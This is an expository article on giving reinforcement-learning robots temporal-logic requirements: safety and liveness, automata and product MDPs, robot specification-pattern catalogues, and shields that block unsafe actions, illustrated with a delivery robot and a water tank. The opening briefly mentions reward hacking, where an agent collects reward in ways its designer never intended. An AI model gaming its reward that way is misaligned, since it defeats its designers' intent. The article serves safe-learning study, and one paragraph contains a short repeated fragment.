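# Temporal-logic requirements on reinforcement-learning robots: safety, liveness, request-response and recharging

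## Learning robots and requirements on behaviour over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. The method suits robots because nobody has to work out in advance how the robot should move, or exactly how the world will respond. But someone has to write the reward, which is hard to do well. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) write that complex goals require tedious reward tuning, which can produce brittle agents. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking, where the agent collects reward in a way its designer never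 intended.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is another way to state what a robot should do. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a language for reasoning about programs. Its formulas describe entire sequences of events, such as never entering the stairwell, eventually reaching the desk, or answering every call. A formula used as a condition on the robot's behaviour is called a requirement. Each run of the robot either meets the requirement or does not, so a quick delivery cannot offset a fall.

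### A delivery robot and how it learns

One example is a delivery robot in an office corridor seven cells long and two lanes wide. Its charger is at the west end of the north lane, and the desk where it delivers is at the east end. A stairwell opens off the north lane halfway between them. The floor there is slippery, so a robot that drives into the cell beside the opening slides down the stairs one time in ten and then stays where it fell. The south lane has no such danger. Two rooms open off it, and one has a call button. The battery holds twenty units. Each move uses one unit, waiting uses none, and a stop at the charger refills the battery.

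The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Here each state combines the robot's cell (one of 17, including the stairwell and the rooms), its charge from 0 to 20, and whether someone is pressing the button, which makes 17 × 21 × 2 = 714 states. The actions are moving in one of four directions and waiting. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

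The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the robot starts at the charger, and the designer pays 1 for arriving at the desk, nothing for anything else, and ends the run there. The north lane takes six moves and succeeds nine times in ten, so it is worth 0.9γ⁵. The south lane takes eight moves and always succeeds, so it is worth γ⁷. The safe route wins only if γ² is greater than 0.9, which means a discount factor above about 0.949. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy drives past the stairs, for a value of 0.53 against 0.48.

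At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.7 for falling is enough to make the robot go round by the south lane. But if the robot slipped only once in a hundred times, the penalty would have to exceed 13, and the designer usually does not know the slip rate beforehand.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in a textbook grid world with one goal cell (+1), one fire cell (−1) and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The agent was meant to learn either of two very cautious policies, which move at right angles to the danger when next to the fire and rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, agents trained with the usual reward learned policies that did not quite match either one, whereas a reward computed for this purpose quickly produced a match.

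The learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to explore. A common rule is to take the action that looks best so far, but with a small probability ε to pick an action at random. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, estimates the discounted reward that follows each action in each state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that it is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. That includes driving north from the cell beside the stairs. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, a robot in that cell picks this action by chance one time in fifty, so over 35 visits a fall from exploration alone is slightly more likely than not. After a fall in training, somebody carries the robot back to the charger and starts a new run. A robot that meets a requirement after training may therefore have violated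 it during training.

### Four operators and one trace

A formula mentions propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current moment. The robot has seven:

- *hazard*: it is in the stairwell
- *goal*: it is at the desk
- *charger*: it is at the charger
- *request*: someone is pressing the call button
- *answer*: it is in the room with the button
- *low*: ten units of charge or fewer remain
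- *empty*: no charge remains

A trace is the sequence of true propositions, moment by moment, that one run produces. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators. At moment i of a trace:

- **X φ** (next) holds if φ holds at moment i + 1.
- **F φ** (eventually) holds if φ holds at i or at some later moment.
- **G φ** (always) holds if φ holds at i and at every later moment.
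- **φ U ψ** (until) holds if ψ holds at some moment j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every moment from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at moment 0. The temporal operators X and U are enough, since F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

In one short trace, the robot starts one cell west of the desk and drives onto it just as someone presses the button. It then turns back along the north lane and slides down the stairs.

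| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, 5, 6, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | north lane, cell 6 | desk | north lane, cell 6 | north lane, cell 5 | stairwell |
| True propositions | none | goal, request | none | none | hazard |

F goal is true of this trace because *goal* holds at moment 1. G ¬hazard is false because *hazard* holds from moment 4 onwards. The formula (¬hazard) U goal, "no hazard until goal", is true because the robot reaches the desk at moment 1 and is not in the stairwell at moment 0. Its later fall does not affect this formula. X refers to the next moment, so X (goal ∧ request) holds only at moment 0.

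Traces are endless by convention. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) make a finished run endless by repeating its last state, and the stairwell state is repeated in the same way here.

So a robot that crashes after arriving has satisfied F goal. The opposite failure is a robot that never leaves its charger, which is certain to satisfy both G ¬hazard and G ¬empty but delivers nothing. Abel and colleagues observe that the task of reaching the goal quickly in their grid world does not, by itself, distinguish walking straight into the fire from staying at the start forever. F goal does not distinguish them either. G ¬hazard does, but alone it ranks the idle robot equal to the best one. The delivery robot needs both formulas, G ¬hazard ∧ F goal.

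### Safety and liveness

The distinction between these two kinds of demand comes from work on computer programs in which several processes run at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called a claim that something will not happen a safety property, for example that a process never puts a message into a full buffer. He called a claim that something must happen a liveness property, for example that a program terminates. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) dates the exact definition of safety to 1984 and credits the exact definition of liveness to Alpern and Schneider in 1985.

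A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. G ¬hazard is a safety property because once *hazard* has occurred, no continuation can satisfy the requirement. F goal is a liveness property because *goal* can still occur after any finite beginning.

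"Can" has a purely logical sense here, so the continuation may be any sequence of propositions, including sequences the robot could never produce. A robot at the bottom of the stairs will not reach the desk, yet F goal is still a liveness property, because a trace in which *goal* follows *hazard* is a legitimate sequence. This classification depends only on the formula, not on the building. In the building, a single identifiable step can end the robot's chance of satisfying F goal, and a learner has to discover which steps do so.

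Adding a deadline to the liveness property "eventually reach the desk" turns it into a safety property, such as "reach the desk within ten steps". If the robot has not reached the desk after ten steps, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement.

Someone watching the robot can recognise a broken safety property at the moment it breaks, and with some foresight can step in just before. They can never tell by watching that the liveness property F goal has failed, because the robot may still set off later. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, whereas to prove liveness one looks for a quantity that shrinks but cannot do so for ever, such as the number of moves left to the desk.

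Many useful requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "No hazard until goal" is not a safety property, because the idle robot violates it even though every finite beginning of its run could still be continued in a way that satisfies it. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing that happens later can make up for a fall before delivery. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example and split it into a safety part and a liveness part, both of which must hold. For the robot, the safety part is that *hazard* does not occur before *goal*, and the liveness part is that *goal* eventually occurs. The idle robot satisfies only the safety part, while a robot that falls and is then carried to the desk satisfies only the liveness part.

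They prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the result can also be proved using finite beginnings of traces. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy the requirement. Let S be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has a continuation in P; this is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with everything outside S. Both S and L contain P, and any trace in both must lie in P, so their conjunction is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation lies in P, it also lies in L. If none does, every continuation falls outside S and therefore lies in L.

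Applied to (¬hazard) U goal, this recipe gives the expected safety part, but the liveness part is F (goal ∨ hazard), which means that the robot eventually either delivers or falls. This is weaker than F goal, but either formula combined with the safety part gives the original requirement. The split is therefore not unique, and an engineer would write F goal, if only because a fall should not satisfy the liveness requirement. Logicians also classify properties more finely, and roboticists have collected the formulas that recur in practice into catalogues of patterns.

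### Memory: the automaton and the product

A requirement applies to a whole run, while a reward function in an MDP scores one step at a time. For example, the robot may have to deliver and then return to its charger without falling, which is written G ¬hazard ∧ F (goal ∧ F charger). If we leave out the battery and the button, the state is just the robot's cell. In the middle of the south lane, the robot should move east before the delivery and west after it, but the cell does not record whether the delivery has happened.

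A policy that fixes one action for each cell can make the round trip only by taking the south lane one way and the north lane, which passes the stairs, the other way, so it succeeds at most nine times in ten. A policy that stays in the south lane and tosses a coin at each cell to decide whether to go on or turn back eventually completes the trip, after 128 moves on average. With one bit of memory, the robot needs sixteen moves and never goes near the stairs.

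Rewards have the same problem. If the designer rewards the robot for standing at the charger, to encourage it to return, a robot that never leaves the charger collects the reward at every step. The reward should depend on whether the robot has already been to the desk, which can't be determined from its current cell.

Abel and colleagues proved that no reward on states and actions can express certain tasks. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then either action is optimal in either state, so the two unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both states, are optimal too. Such a reward also can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. In addition to counterexamples like these, *On the Limitations of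 Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a reward to exist in three classes of task.

The remedy is to put the missing piece of history into the state. An automaton is a small machine that reads the trace and records how far a requirement has been met or broken. For (¬hazard) U goal two states suffice, *undelivered* and *delivered*:

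- In *undelivered*, where it starts, the automaton moves to *delivered* when it reads *goal*. If it reads *hazard* without *goal*, the run ends as a violation. On anything else it stays put.
- In *delivered* it stays for good, whatever it reads, because the run has met the requirement.

(A full drawing would show the violation as a third, dead state.)

The product is the learning problem whose states are pairs: the robot's own state s and the automaton's state q. With seventeen cells that makes 34 pairs, apart from the violation. When the robot takes action a, its next state s′ follows the old probabilities, and the automaton then reads the propositions true in s′, written L(s′), and makes its move δ:

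P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The designer can now give a reward of 1 for the step from *undelivered* to *delivered* and 0 for every other step. A run that meets the requirement receives one discounted reward, and any other run receives none. As γ approaches 1, the expected sum therefore approaches the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run under the given policy meets the requirement. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove more generally that, for LTL formulas and with their reward on the product, some discount factor close enough to 1 makes the reward-maximising policy also maximise the satisfaction probability. In the corridor, a discount factor above 0.949 is close enough.

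The same two states are enough for the round trip. The robot drives east through the south lane while the automaton is in *undelivered* and west once it is in *delivered*, and it receives a second reward when the automaton reads *charger* in *delivered*. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this construction a reward machine and use it for an office robot that must bring coffee to a room without stepping on any decorations. The same move into the room earns a reward of 1 if the robot has already picked up coffee and 0 if it has not.

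The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or build the full product. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that it only has to store the automaton's current state and update it from the propositions it observes. The extra states do mean that the robot needs more experience, since it must learn what to do in each cell twice. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid much of this extra experience by using the automaton's known rules. After every real move, the learner works out what would have followed from each automaton state and learns from all of those cases. For example, a trip to the desk after the delivery is done also teaches the robot how to get there when it still has a delivery to make.

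Researchers in program verification had the same idea much earlier. Lamport recalls asserting in his 1977 paper that adding suitable variables to a program turns any safety property into a condition on single states. The automaton state is such a variable. Adding it turns the safety part of "no hazard until goal" into G (delivered ∨ ¬hazard), which can be checked one moment at a time.

The designer does have to supply the formula and a reliable way to tell which propositions are true. Parac and Ardon (2026) note in *RM-VLM* that engineers normally build the second by hand for each environment, often from internal data that a robot with only a camera would not have. If the robot mistakes another desk for its own, the automaton moves to *delivered* and stays there.

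A finite automaton also has finite memory, so it cannot, for instance, count visits without limit. The automaton for "no hazard until goal" can stop checking once the robot reaches the goal safely, because the requirement has then been met. A robot that must patrol the corridor for ever never reaches such a point, so its requirement needs a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often.

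## The catalogue of requirements found in robot missions

Temporal logic allows infinitely many formulas, but people who use it mostly write the same few kinds. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) tested this idea on 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering hardware, communication protocols, databases and other systems. They found that 511 (92%) matched one of eight patterns. Three patterns made up 80%: one thing always follows another, something always holds, or something never happens. The researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, but the same three patterns were the most common, in the same order, among the rest.

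A pattern is a formula with blanks, accompanied by a name, a stated purpose and examples of its use. The engineer chooses a pattern and fills in the blanks, which can save a lot of work. One example in the paper is the requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and its doors opening there. Writing this in LTL takes five nested "until" operators.

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) built a similar catalogue for mobile robots in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, and a journal version followed in 2021. They searched four major robotics journals and conferences from 2013 to 2017 for papers on robot movement that stated a mission, and found 306 papers and 245 requirements in ordinary language. Two of the researchers labelled the requirements with keywords such as "patrol". They then merged keywords that named the same problem, such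 as "visit" and "reach", and dropped those that described only an action, such as "balance".

The finished catalogue has 22 patterns in three groups. Ten concern movement: five for reaching a set of places and five for returning to them for ever. Six concern avoidance, including limits on how often the robot may enter a place. The other six concern reactions to events, including waiting for one. These are the main patterns, with a and b standing for places and p and q for any propositions:

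| Pattern | Formula | Plain meaning | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | F a ∧ F b | Go to both places, in either order | F goal ∧ F charger |
| Ordered visit | F (a ∧ F b) ∧ ((¬b) U a) | Go to a and then b, and not to b before a | F (answer ∧ F goal) ∧ ((¬goal) U answer) |
| Patrolling | G F a ∧ G F b | Keep returning to both places | G F goal ∧ G F charger |
| Global avoidance | G ¬a | Never enter a | G ¬hazard |
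| Past avoidance | (¬a) U p | Stay out of a until p happens, and p must happen | (¬hazard) U goal |
| Instantaneous reaction | G (p → q) | Whenever p holds, q holds at the same moment | G (request → answer) |
| Delayed reaction | G (p → F q) | Whenever p holds, q holds then or later | G (request → F answer) |

The instantaneous reaction in the table requires the robot to be in the room already whenever someone presses the button. This pattern suits something the robot can do on the spot, such as sounding a chime. The catalogue also has a prompt reaction, G (p → X q), which allows one step, but a robot at the far end of the corridor still couldn't reach the room in time.

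### What a run can settle so far

"Reach the desk" and "keep returning to the desk" are both liveness requirements, although a single visit satisfies the first and the second requires the robot to return forever. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, drew finer distinctions. They apply a test to finite beginnings of a trace, such as "the robot is at the desk now" or "no call is still waiting", and classify a requirement by how many beginnings must pass. In the typical formulas below, p and q are tests of this kind, which may refer to the past and the present but not to the future.

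| Class | Typical formula | Which beginnings must pass | Patterns from the table above | What a finite observation can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | All | Global avoidance, instantaneous reaction | Can refute, cannot confirm |
| Guarantee | F p | At least one | Visit, ordered visit, past avoidance | Can confirm, cannot refute |
| Obligation | G p ∨ F q | All pass p, or at least one passes q | None | Can confirm by showing q, cannot refute |
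| Recurrence | G F p | Infinitely many | Patrolling, delayed reaction | Neither |
| Persistence | F G p | All from some point on | None | Neither |
| Reactivity | G F p ∨ F G q | Infinitely many pass p, or all from some point on pass q | None | Neither |

Obligation also includes every "and" and "or" combination of safety and guarantee formulas, and reactivity includes every such combination of recurrence and persistence formulas. The delivery robot's basic requirement, G ¬hazard ∧ F goal, is therefore an obligation. A fall violates it, but no finite run can confirm it, because the robot may still fall after delivering. F G charger, a persistence formula, requires the robot to eventually stay at its charger for ever. G F request → G F answer, a reactivity formula, requires the robot to keep visiting the room for ever if calls keep coming for ever. It lets the robot ignore any finite number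 of calls.

The last column describes the typical formulas, but a finite observation can sometimes settle more. "No hazard until goal" is a guarantee property because a safe arrival confirms it, but a fall on the way can also refute it. "Reach the desk within ten steps" is both a safety and a guarantee property, so every run confirms or refutes it by the tenth step.

Delayed reaction is also a recurrence property, though less obviously. Manna and Pnueli show that "every call gets an answer" is equivalent to "at infinitely many moments, no call is waiting". An observer who sees an unanswered call can't yet declare a violation, because the robot may still come. Even a robot that has answered every call so far may ignore the next one.

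The classes overlap. Every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation, every obligation is both a recurrence and a persistence property, and reactivity covers everything LTL can express. If we put each of the 22 robot patterns in its narrowest class, seven are safety properties, seven are guarantees, two are obligations and six are recurrence properties. One of the two obligations is "visit this place exactly n times", which combines "at least n" with "at most n".

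None of the robot mission patterns needs persistence or reactivity, which makes them easier to use in learning. According to *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a manual page for Spot, a program that turns formulas into automata, recurrence properties are exactly those that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. "Deterministic" means that the current state and the propositions fix the next state, as in the automaton used in the delivery robot's product. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for the persistence formula F G p. The software patterns are nearly as convenient. Of 55 LTL templates from an earlier version of that catalogue, Spot classifies 37 as safety and 12 as recurrence, and only three need more than a deterministic Büchi automaton.

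Manna and Pnueli also intended the classes as a checklist. They describe a specification that forbids two processes from being in their critical sections (the parts of the code that need exclusive access) at the same time. A program in which neither process ever enters its critical section satisfies this specification, just as the idle robot satisfies G ¬hazard. A designer who went through the classes one by one would notice that the specification does not require progress.

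### Formulas that allow too much

Suppose the parcel is in the room with the button, and the robot must collect it and take it to the desk. A natural attempt is

F (answer ∧ F goal),

"eventually be in the room, and from then on eventually be at the desk". But the robot can drive to the desk empty-handed, then to the room, and then back to the desk, and the formula is true. It requires a visit to the desk after the room and does not forbid an earlier one. Menghi and colleagues give the same example with a kitchen and an office, as a mistake an expert might make. They correct it by adding a second condition:

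F (answer ∧ F goal) ∧ ((¬goal) U answer).

The "until" keeps the robot away from the desk until it has been to the room. The first part can then be just F goal, because any visit to the desk must come after the visit to the room.

This kind of gap is more troublesome for a learning robot, because the reward for satisfying the first formula is the same for both orders, apart from discounting. The first formula is still useful, and the catalogue lists it separately as a "sequenced visit". *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for "visit street 5, then house 4" in an automatic translator that draws on both catalogues.

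Under the corrected formula, a robot that is at the desk when the trace begins fails before it moves, because *goal* already holds at moment 0. A robot that has just made a delivery is in this position, so the designer should start checking the next delivery only after the robot has left the desk.

Waiting can cause similar trouble. The catalogue's "strict ordered patrolling" forbids a second visit to one place before the robot has been to the next. For the charger and the desk, one part of it is

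G (charger → X ((¬charger) U goal)).

A robot that waits at the charger for a single step violates this formula, because each step there counts as a new visit. Menghi and colleagues offer a variation that replaces *charger* before the arrow with *charger ∧ X ¬charger*, so that the rule applies only when the robot leaves.

"No hazard before the desk" has at least three readings. The catalogue's past avoidance pattern, (¬hazard) U goal, requires the robot to reach the desk. Replacing U with "weak until" (W) keeps only the safety part, so an idle robot satisfies (¬hazard) W goal. Dwyer and colleagues treat "before the desk" as a scope, meaning the stretch of the run to which a requirement applies, and a requirement whose scope never occurs counts as true. Their reading is F goal → ((¬hazard) U goal). A robot that falls down the stairs and stays there satisfies this formula because it never reaches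 the desk.

The weak version is sometimes the right choice. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) use it for a robot that must keep trying to reconnect after losing its signal, because the signal may never return. For zones that a robot must avoid during some activity, they propose G (p → ¬a) and call it stricter than the existing "future avoidance" pattern, G (p → G ¬a). Their formula is actually weaker, because "always" includes the present moment. If p is *low* and a is *answer*, their formula keeps the delivery robot out of the room while its battery is low. Future avoidance keeps it out forever after the first low reading, even once it has recharged.

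### How well the catalogue holds up

Menghi and colleagues checked their formulas in two ways. First, they generated a Büchi automaton for an instance of each pattern and inspected it by hand. The error in the ordered visit is fairly easy to spot in an automaton. When the automaton for F (answer ∧ F goal) reads *goal* in its starting state, it stays there, whereas the automaton for the corrected formula moves to a violation.

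They then tested the patterns in combination on 12 random floor plans, each a 4 × 4 grid with four blocked cells. They wrote ten missions, each with one movement, one avoidance and one reaction pattern, and used NuSMV, a model checker, which searches the possible runs of a finite model for one that violates a formula. They gave it the negation of each mission, so any violating run was a plan for carrying out the mission.

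NuSMV found a plan in 25 of the 120 cases. The results matched what the researchers expected, and the researchers also checked the plans in a robot simulator. This is good evidence against mistakes in the formulas, though the test could only compare them with the researchers' own understanding of each pattern. Real robots also carried out five missions designed with Bosch and PAL Robotics, including a coffee delivery in a university building.

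The catalogue's coverage of robotics is harder to judge. Two of the researchers independently tried to match 436 written requirements, nearly all from projects that used a robot development tool called Spectra, to the patterns. They could express 370 of them. At least one researcher found the wording ambiguous in 102 of these. Both thought another 156 were clear but chose different patterns for them, and they agreed on the remaining 112. The disagreements seem to come more from the vagueness of ordinary language than from any fault in the patterns.

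asure the vagueness of ordinary language more than any fault in the patterns.

The catalogue covers a higher share of existing formulas, 1,154 out of 1,251 (92%). But the original patterns matched only 424 of the 1,216 formulas that came from Spectra. Another 442 matched variations of the reaction patterns that Menghi and colleagues added to the catalogue, and 127 only described a starting state. Spectra accepts only certain forms of LTL, which helps explain why reactions are so common in this collection.

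The space-robot study is a more independent test of the catalogue. Etumi and colleagues collected 116 requirements from 14 sources on rovers, satellites and free-flying robots, and compared them with the catalogue and a later extension of it. Only 41 fitted an existing pattern unchanged, and 34 of those were reactions or included one. Another 52 were variants of existing patterns, often because the requirement applied only in a particular operating mode. Five new patterns, added by the researchers, covered 18 more.

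They also interviewed five experts, almost all of whom found patterns for faults and recovery missing. Several pointed out that a robot may sometimes enter a forbidden zone for a short, tolerable time, but standard LTL can't directly express such a limit in seconds. The experts also raised the management of resources such as the battery. The collection has one requirement of that kind, for Int-Ball2, a free-flying camera robot on the International Space Station. When its charge is low, it must switch to recharging at the next moment. This prompt reaction works because the robot can change its mode in one step. The delivery robot can't reach its charger in one step from most of the corridor, so G (low → X charger) would fail on almost any useful trip.

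## Always safe: blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A delivery robot that is penalized for falling learns from the penalty only after it has fallen. For the robot to satisfy G ¬hazard during training as well as afterwards, something must stop dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. A shield sits between the learner and the motors and blocks or replaces these actions. Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning, and later work on shielded learners builds on its construction.

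In the corridor, the shield blocks the three moves that lead into the slippery cell beside the stairs: east and west along the north lane, and north from the south lane. If a run starts in the cell, the shield also blocks the move north into the stairwell. It allows every other move, so the reward still has to make the robot deliver, and enforcing a liveness requirement such as "answer every call" takes a different kind of shield.

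### From a formula to permitted actions

The designer supplies a safety formula and a coarse model of the environment. Software translates the formula into an automaton with an error state that it enters when the formula is violated. For G ¬hazard, the automaton needs only one other state.

The coarse model lists what can follow each action, without probabilities. For the corridor, it would list two possible results of driving into the cell beside the stairs: the robot ends up in that cell or at the bottom of the stairs. The designer doesn't need to know the slip rate or the reward. The model must include every outcome that occurs, though it may also include some that never do. It can omit any detail that doesn't affect safety, so a small finite model can be enough even when the environment has infinitely many states.

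The software then combines the automaton and the model into a safety game between the robot and the environment. Each game state pairs an automaton state with a model state. On each turn, the robot chooses an action and the environment chooses any outcome that the model allows. Play continues forever, and the robot wins if the game never reaches the error state. This is deliberately pessimistic, because the environment can choose a slide every time, even if a slide really happens one time in ten.

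The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The software finds it by elimination:

1. Start with every state except the error state.
2. Remove each state in which every action has at least one possible outcome outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

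In the corridor the elimination stops at once, because a robot that has not fallen can always wait where it is. Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff to show why the elimination has to repeat. The car has to brake long before the edge, while nothing is visibly wrong. Step 2 first removes the states in which the next move may take the car over the edge, then the states from which no action is guaranteed to avoid those, and so on back to the last point where braking still works.

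### The water tank

The main worked example in the paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, a controller opens or closes the inlet valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, so the controller has to learn which levels are cheap. Meanwhile the tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In LTL, the requirement has four parts:

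G (level > 0)
∧ G (level < 100)
∧ G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and the fourth requires one that has just opened to stay open for as long.

The resulting game has 602 states, after the researchers merge all failures into one state and all cases in which the environment breaks the model into another. Most of the states are winning. With an open valve the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres per second, and with a closed one by between −1 and 0. Counting in whole litres, these rates give the following winning region:

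| Valve | Seconds in this position | Levels from which the controller can stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 3 or more | 1 to 99 |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 2 | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 3 or more | 1 to 99 |

The first round of elimination removes level 1 from the first two rows, because the tank may be empty a second later if the valve must stay closed. The second round removes level 2 from the first row, because a second later the tank may be at level 1 with the valve required to stay closed for another second. Level 3 stays in the first row because, at worst, the level falls to 2 and then to 1, and by then the valve is allowed to open.

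The limits on the valve follow from the table. The shield does not let the valve open above level 93, because three seconds at up to 2 litres each can add 6 litres, and the highest safe level is 99. It does not let the valve close below level 4, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres. A closed valve that is free to move can stay closed until the level falls to 1, but must then open and stay open until the level reaches 4. The shield blocks closing the valve at level 3 even if nobody is going to draw water, because the model allows for someone drawing a litre every second.

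### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the learner decides and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one.

When the shield gives the robot a list of allowed actions, the robot is in effect learning in an MDP with the other actions removed. Each state of this MDP pairs a state of the original MDP with a state of the shield, as in the product, so that the learner can take the shield's state into account. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in any ordinary MDP will therefore find the best policy that the shield permits. The same is true when the shield corrects actions instead, if its rule for choosing replacements stays fixed. For a simple requirement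 such as G ¬hazard, the robot's cell determines the state of the game, so the learner needs no extra information.

Correcting choices also works on a finished policy, and the learner need not be designed with a shield in mind. But the designer must decide how the learner should treat an action that it chose and the robot never performed. Suppose the robot chooses to drive east into the slippery cell and the shield makes it wait instead. The designer can punish the rejected choice, which discourages it without ruling it out. Alternatively, the learner can credit the rejected choice with the reward for waiting. It then learns to treat "drive east" as equivalent to "wait" in the robot's current cell, and the final policy may well choose to drive east there. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

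The learner can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield picks the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield substitutes its own action.

### Why safe actions never run out

The robot must start in the winning region, because no shield can guarantee safety from outside it. Every state in the region has at least one action whose possible outcomes all stay in the region, since the elimination would otherwise have removed that state. The shield permits exactly these actions. Every permitted action therefore leaves the robot in the winning region, where it has another permitted action, so it never reaches the error state. This guarantee holds for any learner, from the first random move of training onward, provided the environment does only what the coarse model allows.

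The shield also blocks only the actions it must block to guarantee safety in every environment that matches the model. If it blocks an action, some outcome allowed by the model leads outside the winning region, and from there the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps, whatever the robot does. One environment that matches the model is an MDP that gives every outcome in the model a positive probability. In that MDP, the blocked action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove.

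The shield blocks no more actions than it must, but what it must block depends on the model. In a model without probabilities, a slide that happens one time in a million counts the same as one that happens one time in ten. If the south lane also had a slippery cell above a stairwell, the shield would keep the robot in the western half of the corridor, where it would be safe but unable to make deliveries.

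*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends the same game to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving at high speed, so its position alone doesn't determine which actions are safe. Acceleration depends on three successive positions and jerk on four. The shield can compute the last position from the action under consideration, so it needs to store only two positions for acceleration and three for jerk. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer are not enough.

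### Shielded learners in simulation

Alshiekh and colleagues first tested their shields on a simulated robot in two grid worlds. In the 9 × 9 grid, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In the 15 × 9 grid, it had to visit two regions while avoiding the walls and another agent that circled the middle. The robot used Q-learning, with a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for each violation. Computing the shields from exact models of the grids took 2 seconds for the 9 × 9 grid and 0.6 seconds for the 15 × 9 grid.

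Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. The shielded ones also tended to learn faster, partly because they could make extra updates. When the shield rejects an action, the learner can revise its estimates for both that action and the one that replaced it, and with three ranked actions it can revise up to four estimates in one step. In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best route. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for violations ended up with less reward than either the shielded robot or an unshielded one with the usual penalty.

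The second test used a simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area. A neural network chose the heading from the car's position and direction. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

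For the water tank, the software needed less than a second. Learners with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. A shield does not always speed up learning, however. In a video game where a submarine must surface for oxygen, the shield prevented violations but did not affect performance.

The paper reports these results mainly as learning curves and does not count violations. This hardly matters for the safety claim, because the proof covers every run in which the model is correct. The experiments are more useful as evidence that a shield does not have to slow learning and that a very coarse model can be enough.

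### If the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because unsafe actions can't be blocked without some idea of which actions are unsafe in which states.

If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won for the robot. This makes sense in the calculation, since the shield only has to work where the model holds, but the guarantee no longer applies after that. If the designer didn't know about the slippery floor, the shield would let the robot drive past the stairs, and the robot could fall even though the proof was correct.

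Probabilistic shields address part of this problem. They can allow a small risk, and some can use probabilities estimated from data.

### Tolerating a small risk

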